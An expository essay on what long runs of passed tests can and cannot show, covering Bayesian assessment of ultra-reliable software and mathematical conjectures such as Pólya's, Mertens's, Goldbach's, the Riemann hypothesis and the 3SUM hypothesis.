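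Better teams might produce versions that do fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could show this for very reliable software. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together only once in several billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers who run them for a century will most likely see no joint failure, and may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Experiments can still refute independence for programs that fail often.

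### Strong beliefs and faster computers

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem. They represent an observer with no initial opinion about the failure rate by treating all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without failure, this observer gives the system a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving a billion more.

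An observer with a more favourable prior can reach a strong conclusion sooner, but mostly because of the prior. In the paper's example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gave the program a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test raised the probability by only four percentage points.

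The committee that wrote DO-178, the aviation industry's guidelines for certifying software, examined methods of estimating the probability of software errors and found none trustworthy enough. It therefore prescribed good development practice and documentation rather than a numerical limit. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) notes that aviation guidance still combines qualitative assurance with probabilities of about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, which nobody demonstrates with a billion failure-free hours.

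Littlewood and Strigini also suggested designing the surrounding system to depend less on software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did this by setting one in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure probability that could be assumed for critical software, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper computers have made much longer tests possible, since engineers can run the software on many simulated machines at once. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the method of judging the results would detect a wrong answer. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the equipment would record a pass whatever the program did. A bad program then has at least a 1 per cent chance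 of passing every test, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a good program cannot exceed 100, even after a billion passes.

They also correct readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. A reactor shutdown program of a few lines is much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

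### The next run, the failure rate and every future run

A run of passes can support the claim that the next run will succeed, that the failure rate is below some bound, or that the program will never fail. It supports these claims to very different degrees, as a calculation by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. Suppose that before testing, every failure probability *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives

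∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same formula, the chance of *n* + 1 passes is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by the chance of *n* passes gives the probability that the next run succeeds after *n* successes:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 passes, the next run will succeed with a probability of 1,001/1,002, or 0.999.

Under the same prior, the probability after *n* passes that the failure rate is below *b* is 1 − (1 − *b*)^(*n* + 1). With 1,000 passes and a bound of 0.003, this probability is 0.95, so here the Bayesian answer agrees with the rule of three.

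The probability that the program will never fail, however, is still zero. A uniform prior spreads probability over infinitely many values of *p*, so the single value *p* = 0 gets none. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, so no number of passes can raise a probability that starts at zero. After *n* passes, the chance that the next *m* runs all pass is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which approaches zero as *m* grows. After 1,000 passes, it is about one half for the next 1,000 runs and about one in 1,000 for the next million. Popper argued that every universal law has probability zero, but in this calculation the zero comes from the choice of prior.

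Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to methods of developing software. If a method has produced ten excellent programs in ten attempts, the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh will be excellent too. The remaining chance of about 8 per cent that it won't be is far too high for a flight-control system, and few methods have even ten well-documented successes.

### Giving a fault-free program a chance

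Many people would accept that a short, simple program might have no faults. Suppose the probability of this is 0.01 before testing, and the program then passes 1,000 tests. A fault-free program is certain to pass, so the posterior probability that the program is fault-free depends on how likely a faulty program was to pass them all.

If the failure rate of a faulty program is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 1/1,001. The posterior is then

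0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,001) = 0.91.

If a fault makes a program fail only once in a million runs, the faulty program still has a 0.999 probability of passing 1,000 tests, so passing them hardly changes the probability that the program has the fault.

| Failure rate of a faulty program | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Posterior probability of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
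| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.027 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 0.010 |

With a failure rate of one in a million, the program would need about 4.6 million passes to reach a probability of one half.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the uniform distribution's apparent caution deceptive. The distribution implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average, so a few passes are enough to make a fault seem very unlikely. But software that has been through careful development and review usually has no faults that obvious left, so a tester who assumes the uniform distribution will become confident much too quickly.

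### The probability of perfection

Zhao and colleagues call a program perfect if it will never fail in the setting where people use it. They ask how much a run of passes can raise the probability of perfection when the assessor knows little about the failure rates of imperfect programs. The assessor states only the probability that the program is perfect and the probability that its failure rate exceeds some level. Many priors fit these two probabilities, so the researchers cautiously choose the one that gives the lowest posterior.

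In one example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the program is perfect, gives a 5 per cent probability to a failure rate above one in 1,000, and gives the remaining 5 per cent to a rate between zero and that. In the worst case, this last rate is so close to zero that no test will ever reveal it. Passing tests can then rule out the high failure rates but not the tiny one, so the posterior probability that the program is perfect can never exceed 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

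| Passes | Perfection, worst prior | Perfection, smooth prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| 100,000 | 0.947 | 0.999 |

The last column shows the result if the assessor also rejects priors that concentrate probability on one non-zero rate. Its calculation uses a family of smooth curves with a single peak, and the researchers believe, but could not prove, that they found the worst curve in the family. So people who agree on the two stated probabilities can still draw different conclusions from 100,000 passes, depending on which failure rates they think are likely if the program is imperfect.

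For many purposes, though, a program with an extremely low failure rate is as good as a perfect one. What matters to airlines and passengers is whether a catastrophic failure will happen while the aircraft are in service. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula for this. If a program is fault-free with probability *f*, and a faulty one fails on each flight with probability *q*, the chance that it survives *n* flights is

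*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first doesn't depend on *n*. A program that is fault-free with probability 0.99 has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving any number of flights. To get the same assurance from a low failure rate, engineers would have to show a rate of about one failure in 10,000 flights to cover 100 flights, one in 100,000 to cover 1,000, and so on.

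US aviation guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that a 90 per cent probability that the software has no dangerous faults could by itself satisfy that wording. But few people would accept the remaining 10 per cent chance of a dangerous fault if such a fault would make the program fail on one flight in 100. Regulators therefore also need evidence that the program would rarely fail even if it had a fault, and a run without failures can provide some.

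Strigini and Povyakalo found a way to use such a run without knowing *q*. Suppose the program has survived *t* flights, and *u* = (1 − *q*)ᵗ is the chance that a faulty program would have done so. The probability that it survives another *t* is

(*f* + (1 − *f*)*u*²) / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*u*).

The probability of survival is high when *q* is close to 1, because *u* is then close to 0 and the passes have almost ruled out a fault. It is also high when *q* is close to 0, because *u* is then close to 1 and a fault would hardly ever matter. The probability is lowest somewhere in between, and calculus gives the minimum as 2√*f*/(1 + √*f*), which holds however bad or good a faulty program is. Spreading the probability over many values of *q* provably can't give a lower result. The table shows these minimum probabilities for different lengths of future service.

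| Prior probability of no faults | As many flights again | Ten times as many | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, whereas all the aircraft of one type may eventually make 100 million or more. The tests can't justify confidence in all those flights, but they may justify it for the first six months with a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong, those months count as evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. Doubling 1,000 flights about 17 times gives more than 100 million.

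This account makes sense of an otherwise puzzling practice, but it depends on a high prior probability that the software is fault-free and on a slow start to service. With a prior of 0.9, the chance of a catastrophic failure during a first period of service ten times as long as the tests could be as high as 7 per cent. The early flights would also serve as further tests, with passengers aboard.

A single failure shows that the program is not fault-free, so the probability of perfection drops to zero and the worst-case failure rate becomes very high. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because when a supposedly faultless system fails, operators usually take it out of service until someone has found the cause.

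### Where the prior comes from

A proof that the program meets its specification can justify a high prior, as can a very simple design or the record of earlier programs, though that record is harder to interpret. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) explains that a failure rate describes one program, whereas the probability of perfection can describe a process for making programs, as the proportion of perfect programs among all those the process might have produced for the same problem. People can't estimate this proportion by counting the perfect programs among earlier products, because they can't tell which ones were perfect. They know only that some have run for a long time without failing.

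Littlewood and Strigini complain in their 2011 review that the industry doesn't collect data it could, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

Even a moderate probability of perfection can be valuable in a system with a backup. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown programs and is in danger only if both fail. One is complicated and fails on one demand in 10,000. The other is very simple and has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that the probability of both failing on a demand is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Their result doesn't rely on the assumption that made the three-version argument fail. It allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails every time the main program does. It assumes only that, once the two probabilities are known, the main program is equally likely to fail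 whether or not the backup is perfect.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The worst-case calculations above use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who can't justify a complete prior states only a few probabilities that the evidence supports. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those probabilities and takes the lowest posterior probability that any of them gives for the claim being assessed.

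Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting future runs without failure. In one example, the aim is a 99 per cent probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Assuming the exact shape of the prior therefore removes about nine tenths of the testing that would otherwise be required.

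After one failure, the totals are 9,229 demands with the uniform prior and more than 52,000 with the conservative priors. For some choices of range, no number of later successes is enough. Salako and Muhammad also warn that no single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. The prior that gives the lowest probability for the next 46 demands may be optimistic for the next 1,000, so an assessor has to search for the most cautious prior again for each claim.

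The method can also show how much old evidence counts when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this case, 1,000 winter traffic situations without failure count as much as about 120 in summer. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10 per cent doubt that summer is no more dangerous.

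Conservative priors don't make up for poor records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that determines when a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

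### Whether the tests resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of what the program will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's failure rate depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. If an input is 100 times as common in service as in the tests, a fault it triggers will cause failures 100 times as often. As long as no input is more than 100 times as common, the bound from the rule of three rises to at most 300/*n*. If an input occurs in service but never in the tests, the tests give no bound on the failures it may cause.

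The probability of perfection is less sensitive to this problem. A program with no faults will work in a new environment even if inputs occur there with different frequencies, as long as the environment brings no new kinds of input and requires the same responses. But tests can't show that the program correctly handles inputs they leave out.

The calculations also assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure makes another more likely, so successes and failures come in clusters. In the extreme case, a program that passes the first test passes them all. A program that fails on one demand in 100 would then have a 99 per cent chance of passing a million tests.

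An assessor may have a slight doubt that test results are independent, such as a 5 per cent probability that successes and failures cluster. The cautious estimate of confidence in a low failure rate then rises at first with the number of passes, but after a very long run it starts to fall and eventually approaches zero.

Suppose, for example, that an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the tests are independent and the program fails once in 100,000 demands. The other 5 per cent is for the possibility that the program fails once in 100 demands but the tests are so alike that it passes them all or fails them all. A thousand passes hardly change these probabilities. In a million tests, though, the good program would fail about ten times on average, and its chance of never failing is one in 22,000. The bad program has a 99 per cent chance of passing them all, so after a million passes its probability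 rises from 5 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

The effect depends on the assessor having ruled out the possibility that the program never fails. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results showing that doubts about independence matter much less once the assessor gives that possibility some probability. If the assessor has ruled it out, an extremely long run of passes may mean that the tests were too easy or that the equipment was not detecting failures. More tests of the same kind cannot show which, so the assessor has to examine the tests themselves, for example by putting a known fault into the program and checking that they find it.

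## Mathematical conjectures that survived long searches for a counterexample

Apart from an occasional computing error, every check of a claim about whole numbers is exact. Anyone who counts the prime factors of 12 correctly will find three (2 × 2 × 3), whereas a tester of flight software has to worry that the equipment may miss a failure. But just as software tests may not resemble real use, the numbers mathematicians can check may not resemble the rest. Several conjectures (claims proposed but not proved) passed millions or billions of checks and turned out to be false.

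### Two running totals

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya compared numbers with an even number of prime factors, such as 10 (2 × 5), to those with an odd number, such as 12 (2 × 2 × 3). The number 1 has no prime factors, so it counts as even. Counting up from 1, a running total rises by 1 for each number of the even kind and falls by 1 for each of the odd kind. Pólya conjectured that the total never rises above zero from 2 onwards.

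Franz Mertens had proposed a similar conjecture in 1897. His total skips every number divisible by the square of a prime, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. He conjectured that the total up to any whole number *x* greater than 1 is less than √*x* away from zero.

| Number | Prime factors | Pólya's total | Mertens's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 0 | −1 |
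| 5 | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | −1 | −2 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 0 | −1 |

At 10, Mertens's total is −1 and its limit is √10, or about 3.2, so both conjectures hold up to there.

Pólya had numerical evidence for his conjecture up to 1,500, according to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011). In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved the conjecture false and estimated that it failed around 10³⁶¹. Two years later Sherman Lehman found a failure at only 906,180,359, and Minoru Tanaka later showed that the first failure is at 906,150,257.

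Mertens calculated his totals by hand up to 10,000. Robert von Sterneck continued the work and proposed a stronger limit, half of √*x* for every *x* above 200. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026) reports that Cohen and Dress computed every total up to 7.8 billion and found the first exception to von Sterneck's limit. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed every total up to 10¹⁶ and found no exception to Mertens's own limit.

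By then mathematicians had known for 31 years that the conjecture was false. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that a counterexample exists, but nobody has found one. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, showed that the smallest is below about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits. A proof can therefore refute a mathematical conjecture without producing a counterexample, whereas refuting "all swans are white" requires someone to see a black swan.

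### Passes that could not have been failures

Pólya's conjecture held for 906,150,255 numbers in a row before its first failure. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a failure at the next number would have been about one in 906 million. But that rule is for independent tests, and these were far from independent. The running total in the conjecture changes by exactly 1 at each step, so if it is at −5,000, the conjecture cannot fail for the next 5,000 numbers. Near 100 million, the total is typically several thousand below zero. Most of the checks therefore had no chance of finding a failure.

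If a number were as likely to have an even number of prime factors as an odd number, with no pattern from one number to the next, the running total of evens minus odds would behave like heads minus tails in a series of fair coin tosses. The chance that such a total never rises above zero in *n* tosses is about √(2/(π*n*)), which is 2 per cent for 1,500 tosses and about 1 in 38,000 for 906 million. Pólya's table therefore favoured his conjecture over coin tossing by about 50 to 1. Extending it to 906 million would have taken 600,000 times as much work and raised the ratio to only 38,000 to 1. The ratio rises slowly because each total differs from the previous one by only 1, so the checks are not independent. If they were independent, each with an even chance of passing, the chance of passing all 906 million would be 1 in 2 to the power of 906 million.

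Even then, the run would have been evidence against coin tossing rather than for the conjecture. In fact the total tends to be negative, averaging about −0.68√*x*, but it fluctuates, and occasionally the fluctuations are large enough to make it positive. A mathematician who had thought of this third possibility would also have expected a long run of passes, so the run could hardly distinguish it from the conjecture.

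### Waves on a logarithmic scale

The fluctuations come from the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859. It is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers *s* = *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The function is zero at infinitely many points with *a* between 0 and 1. Each of these zeros adds a wave to counts of primes and prime factors. If Mertens's conjecture were true, Kim and Nguyen explain, his total *M*(*x*) would follow the formula

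*M*(*x*)/√*x* ≈ sum of 2α cos(γ ln *x* − ψ),

with one term for each zero at a positive height. Here γ is the zero's height (its value of *b*), and α and ψ fix the size and starting point of its wave.

Because the waves depend on the logarithm of *x*, each wave repeats whenever *x* is multiplied by a fixed factor. The slowest wave comes from the lowest zero, at height 14.13, and completes a cycle whenever *x* grows by 56 per cent. All the numbers up to 10¹⁶ cover only about 83 of its cycles. The count of cases is therefore misleading, because 10¹⁶ consecutive checks cover only a short stretch of a few slow waves.

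The largest wave, which is also the slowest, has a height of only 0.18, so *M*(*x*) can exceed √*x* only where many waves peak almost together. The heights of all the waves add up to infinity, so enough of them peaking together could exceed any limit. Odlyzko and te Riele used an algorithm for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to find a value of ln *x* at which the largest waves nearly coincided. They proved that *M*(*x*)/√*x* sometimes exceeds 1.06 and sometimes falls below −1.009. Hurst later improved these figures to 1.826 and −1.837.

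Kim and Nguyen quote an estimate by Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune that the peaks of |*M*(*x*)|/√*x* grow like ½√(ln ln ln *x*). The triple logarithm is small even when *x* is enormous.

| *x* | ln ln ln *x* | Estimated peak of \|*M*(*x*)\|/√*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.69 | 0.65 |
| 10 to the power of a million | 2.68 | 0.82 |
| e^(5.15 × 10²³) | 4.00 | 1.00 |

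This estimate puts the first failure near the number in the last row. Kim and Nguyen's bound shows that it comes much earlier, which casts doubt on the formula. The formula gives 0.97 at their bound, but the ratio has already passed 1 by then. An error of 3 per cent in the peak made the exponent of the predicted first failure 26,000 times too large. Either way, direct search is hopeless, and *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) describes attempts to find the exact location of the first counterexample as futile at present.

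Similar waves affect the count of primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that near a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime. Integrating 1/ln *t* from 0 to *x* gives the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), which estimates the number of primes up to *x*. The estimate is 6.2 for the 4 primes up to 10, 30.1 for the 25 up to 100, and 177.6 for the 168 up to 1,000. Up to a million it is 130 too high, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* reports, and it is never too low up to 10¹⁹.

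John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the two counts change places infinitely often, which refutes the natural conjecture that li(*x*) is always too high. Mathematicians have located a change near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ and ruled out any below 10¹⁹, but there could be an earlier one in between. The estimate is usually too high because li(*x*) in effect also counts the square of each prime as half a prime, which adds about √*x*/ln *x*. The largest wave is only 0.14 times this size, so again many waves must coincide to reverse the order. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated, on standard assumptions about the zeros, that the prime count exceeds li(*x*) on about one part in four million of the number line, measured on a logarithmic scale.

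Some reversals come early enough to find by counting. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11, usually outnumber those that leave 1, such as 5, 13 and 17. *On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) notes that John Leech found a reversal at 26,861, and it is the first. A search that stopped at 20,000 would have found no reversal, just as counting has found none for li(*x*).

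A list of passes also leaves out how narrowly each case passed. *On the Smallest Counterexample to the Log-Concavity of the D'Arcais Polynomials* (2026) examines a pattern in which the square of one quantity is at least the product of two others, all three calculated from the divisors of whole numbers. Among the numbers most likely to break the pattern, the square is about 1.20 times the product near 73 million, 1.15 times near 1.1 billion and 1.03 times near 3.4 trillion. The paper's estimate for the first failure is 65,214,507,758,400. Someone who recorded the ratio could have seen from its decline that a failure was coming.

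### Reasons to expect failure

Mathematicians had reasons to doubt Mertens's conjecture long before 1985. Suppose each number his total doesn't skip moved it up or down at random. After *x* numbers, the total would typically be about 0.78√*x* from zero, with about a one in five chance of being outside the limit. Such a random total is also certain to eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √*x*.

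This model correctly predicted that the conjecture would fail, but far too early. Above 200, none of the totals Hurst computed reached two-thirds of the limit. A better model keeps the waves and treats only their starting points as random. Their sum is then typically about 0.17, and reaching 1 requires a very rare coincidence. This model also predicts that the conjecture eventually fails, but it accounts for the long run of successes as well.

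In 1942 Albert Ingham found a more exact reason for doubt. If the heights of the zeros are unrelated numbers, their waves must eventually peak as nearly together as anyone likes, and both Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures fail. Either conjecture could be true only if some of the heights, multiplied by suitable whole numbers, added up to exactly zero. Nobody knew of such a relation or had a reason to expect one. The 2011 paper on Pólya's conjecture says that Haselgrove's disproof "came as no major surprise". Mathematicians learned more from Ingham's argument than they would have from extending the table from 1,500 to 900 million.

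### Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 is 5 + 23 or 11 + 17. People had checked the conjecture up to 10⁴ in the nineteenth century (*GoldbachGPU*, 2026). *Empirical Verification of the Even Goldbach Conjecture and Computation of Prime Gaps* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2014) verified it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which is still the record. For each even number, the program found the smallest prime that leaves another prime when subtracted from it. The project reached its limit in April 2012 and then double-checked the first tenth of the range (*Goldbach conjecture verification*).

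Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December 2026. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh, 2026) announced a proof in November, but according to its abstract, the proof works by showing that the number of ways to write 2*n* as a sum of two primes is O(*n*/ln² *n*). This is an upper bound, which alone cannot rule out an even number that is not the sum of two primes. In September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker claim, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). It showed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Primes satisfy this condition, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3), so 20 = 8 + 12 satisfies the weaker claim even though neither 8 nor 12 is prime.

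The Goldbach checks have helped to prove a related theorem, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott proved this for all numbers above 10²⁷, so a finite check of the remaining numbers could complete the proof. There were too many to check one at a time, but subtracting a slightly smaller prime from an odd number can leave an even number under 4 × 10¹⁸, which the Goldbach project has shown to be the sum of two primes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues combined this method with a known result about the gaps between primes to extend the three-prime claim to 8.37 × 10²⁶, and further computations covered the numbers from there to 10²⁷.

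The best reason for confidence in Goldbach's own conjecture comes from a random model. In the 1930s Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as if they were chosen at random, with each number near *t* having a 1/ln *t* chance of being prime. There are 500,000 ways to split a million into two whole numbers, ignoring order. If each part had an independent chance of about 1 in 13.8 of being prime, both would be prime in about 2,600 of these splits. This estimate is too low, because when one part is odd the other must be odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a randomly chosen number of that size. Allowing for this doubles the estimate to 5,200, and the true number is 5,402.

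For even numbers near 4 × 10¹⁸, the model gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to write each as a sum of two primes. If the ways were independent, the chance that such a number had none would be about 1 in e^(2 × 10¹⁵), and the chance falls so fast for larger numbers that adding them all up makes almost no difference. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would therefore most likely be small, and people checked small numbers first. The counterexamples to Mertens's conjecture are among numbers far too large to check. The same number of passes is much better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than for Mertens's, because the Goldbach search covered the numbers where a failure was most likely.

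The model can go badly wrong if it leaves out a regularity. Without the correction for odd and even numbers, it would give 1,000,001 about 2,600 ways too. In fact there are none, because one of two numbers that add up to an odd number must be even, the only even prime is 2, and the other number would then be 999,999, which is divisible by 3. Godfrey Hardy and Littlewood had published a formula in the 1920s, before Cramér's model, that allows for divisibility by every prime, not just 2. The model's success in predicting the number of ways is better evidence for the conjecture than a list of even numbers that passed the test, since a wrong model could easily predict at least one way for each number but would be unlikely to predict 5,200 when the actual number is 5,402. An unknown regularity could still produce an exception, which is why mathematicians want a proof.

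### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that produce these waves have *a* = ½. A zero with *a* = 0.6 would produce a wave that grew like *x*^0.6 and eventually outgrew the waves from zeros with *a* = ½. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every *x* from 2,657 onwards, the number of primes up to *x* differs from li(*x*) by less than √*x* ln *x*/(8π). When *x* is a million, this bound is 550 and the actual difference is 130.

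A computer can show that a zero is exactly on the line even though it calculates only a limited number of decimal places. A certain real-valued function of the height *b* is zero exactly where the zeta function has a zero on the line. If this function is positive at one height and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them. Another formula gives the total number of zeros up to a given height, on or off the line. If the number of sign changes equals this total, every zero up to that height is on the line. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed the hypothesis in this way up to a height of 3 trillion, a range that contains about 12 trillion zeros.

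Mathematicians also had reason to be cautious about this evidence. The irregularity of the zeros up to height *T* typically grows only like √(ln ln *T*), which is 1.8 at 3 trillion and 2.3 at 10¹⁰⁰, so the zeros computed so far may be unusually well behaved. A better reason to believe the hypothesis was that in the 1940s André Weil had proved a close analogue of it for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with only finitely many elements.

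On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. The communities had also confirmed that the theorem in the proof is the same as the hypothesis as stated in Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib. Experts had examined that statement beforehand. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) shows why this check is needed. It gives a version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean with subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 is 0. In that version 3 + 3 counts as a way to make every even number from 6 upwards, so Lean correctly accepts a proof of a different claim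 from Goldbach's.

Mertens's conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis, so a mathematician who believed the conjecture could have counted the 12 trillion zeros known to fit the hypothesis as successful predictions. But Mertens's conjecture is false, and inferring it from any number of such zeros would have been affirming the consequent.

### Two hypotheses about algorithms

Computer scientists also make universal claims, such as that no algorithm can solve a given problem faster than some limit, and they test these claims by looking for a faster algorithm. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. For −8, −3, 1, 5, 7 and 10 the answer is yes, since −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, looks for a suitable pair among the others by working inwards from both ends of the list, moving down from the top if the sum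 is too large and up from the bottom if it is too small. This takes about *n*² steps, so a list twice as long takes four times as long. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of *n* places, given the lengths of the direct roads, and the classical methods take about *n*³ steps.

The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount, however small, and the shortest-paths hypothesis was the same claim about the exponent 3. Decades of work had produced only savings that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) still called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier". Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a co-author of that paper, helped to overturn the hypothesis in October. *Truly Subquadratic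 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for shortest paths. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

These savings are tiny for any list a computer could store. With a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent, and halving the time would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures also ignore the constant factors in the new method, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The old failures were therefore good evidence that programmers would not soon have a much faster method for lists of ordinary size, but poor evidence for the hypotheses, which were about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

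A failed attempt to find a faster algorithm is evidence against one only to the extent that the attempt was likely to find it. If a faster algorithm exists and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it, a hundred independent attempts will all fail about 90 per cent of the time. The actual attempts were not independent, since researchers learn from the same papers and try similar techniques. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried approaches like the successful one with other algebraic identities, without success. The successful approach used an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and Don Coppersmith used in 1982 to multiply long, thin tables of numbers, so the main ingredients had been available for more than 40 years. The new algorithm computes only the entries of the product that it needs and skips the steps that serve only the others.

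Theorists had also relied on reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. They had shown that a faster algorithm for any of a large group of problems would give a faster one for shortest paths, and similarly for 3SUM. Nobody had found a faster algorithm for any problem in either group, so "the evidence seemed good", Alman and Vassilevska Williams write. The reductions did widen the search, because a faster algorithm for any problem in a group would have refuted that group's hypothesis. But the problems within each group were equivalent, so the failure to find faster algorithms for them was evidence for one claim rather than for dozens. Both groups also reduced to a single problem about triangles in networks, and when Claude solved a version of it, both hypotheses failed.

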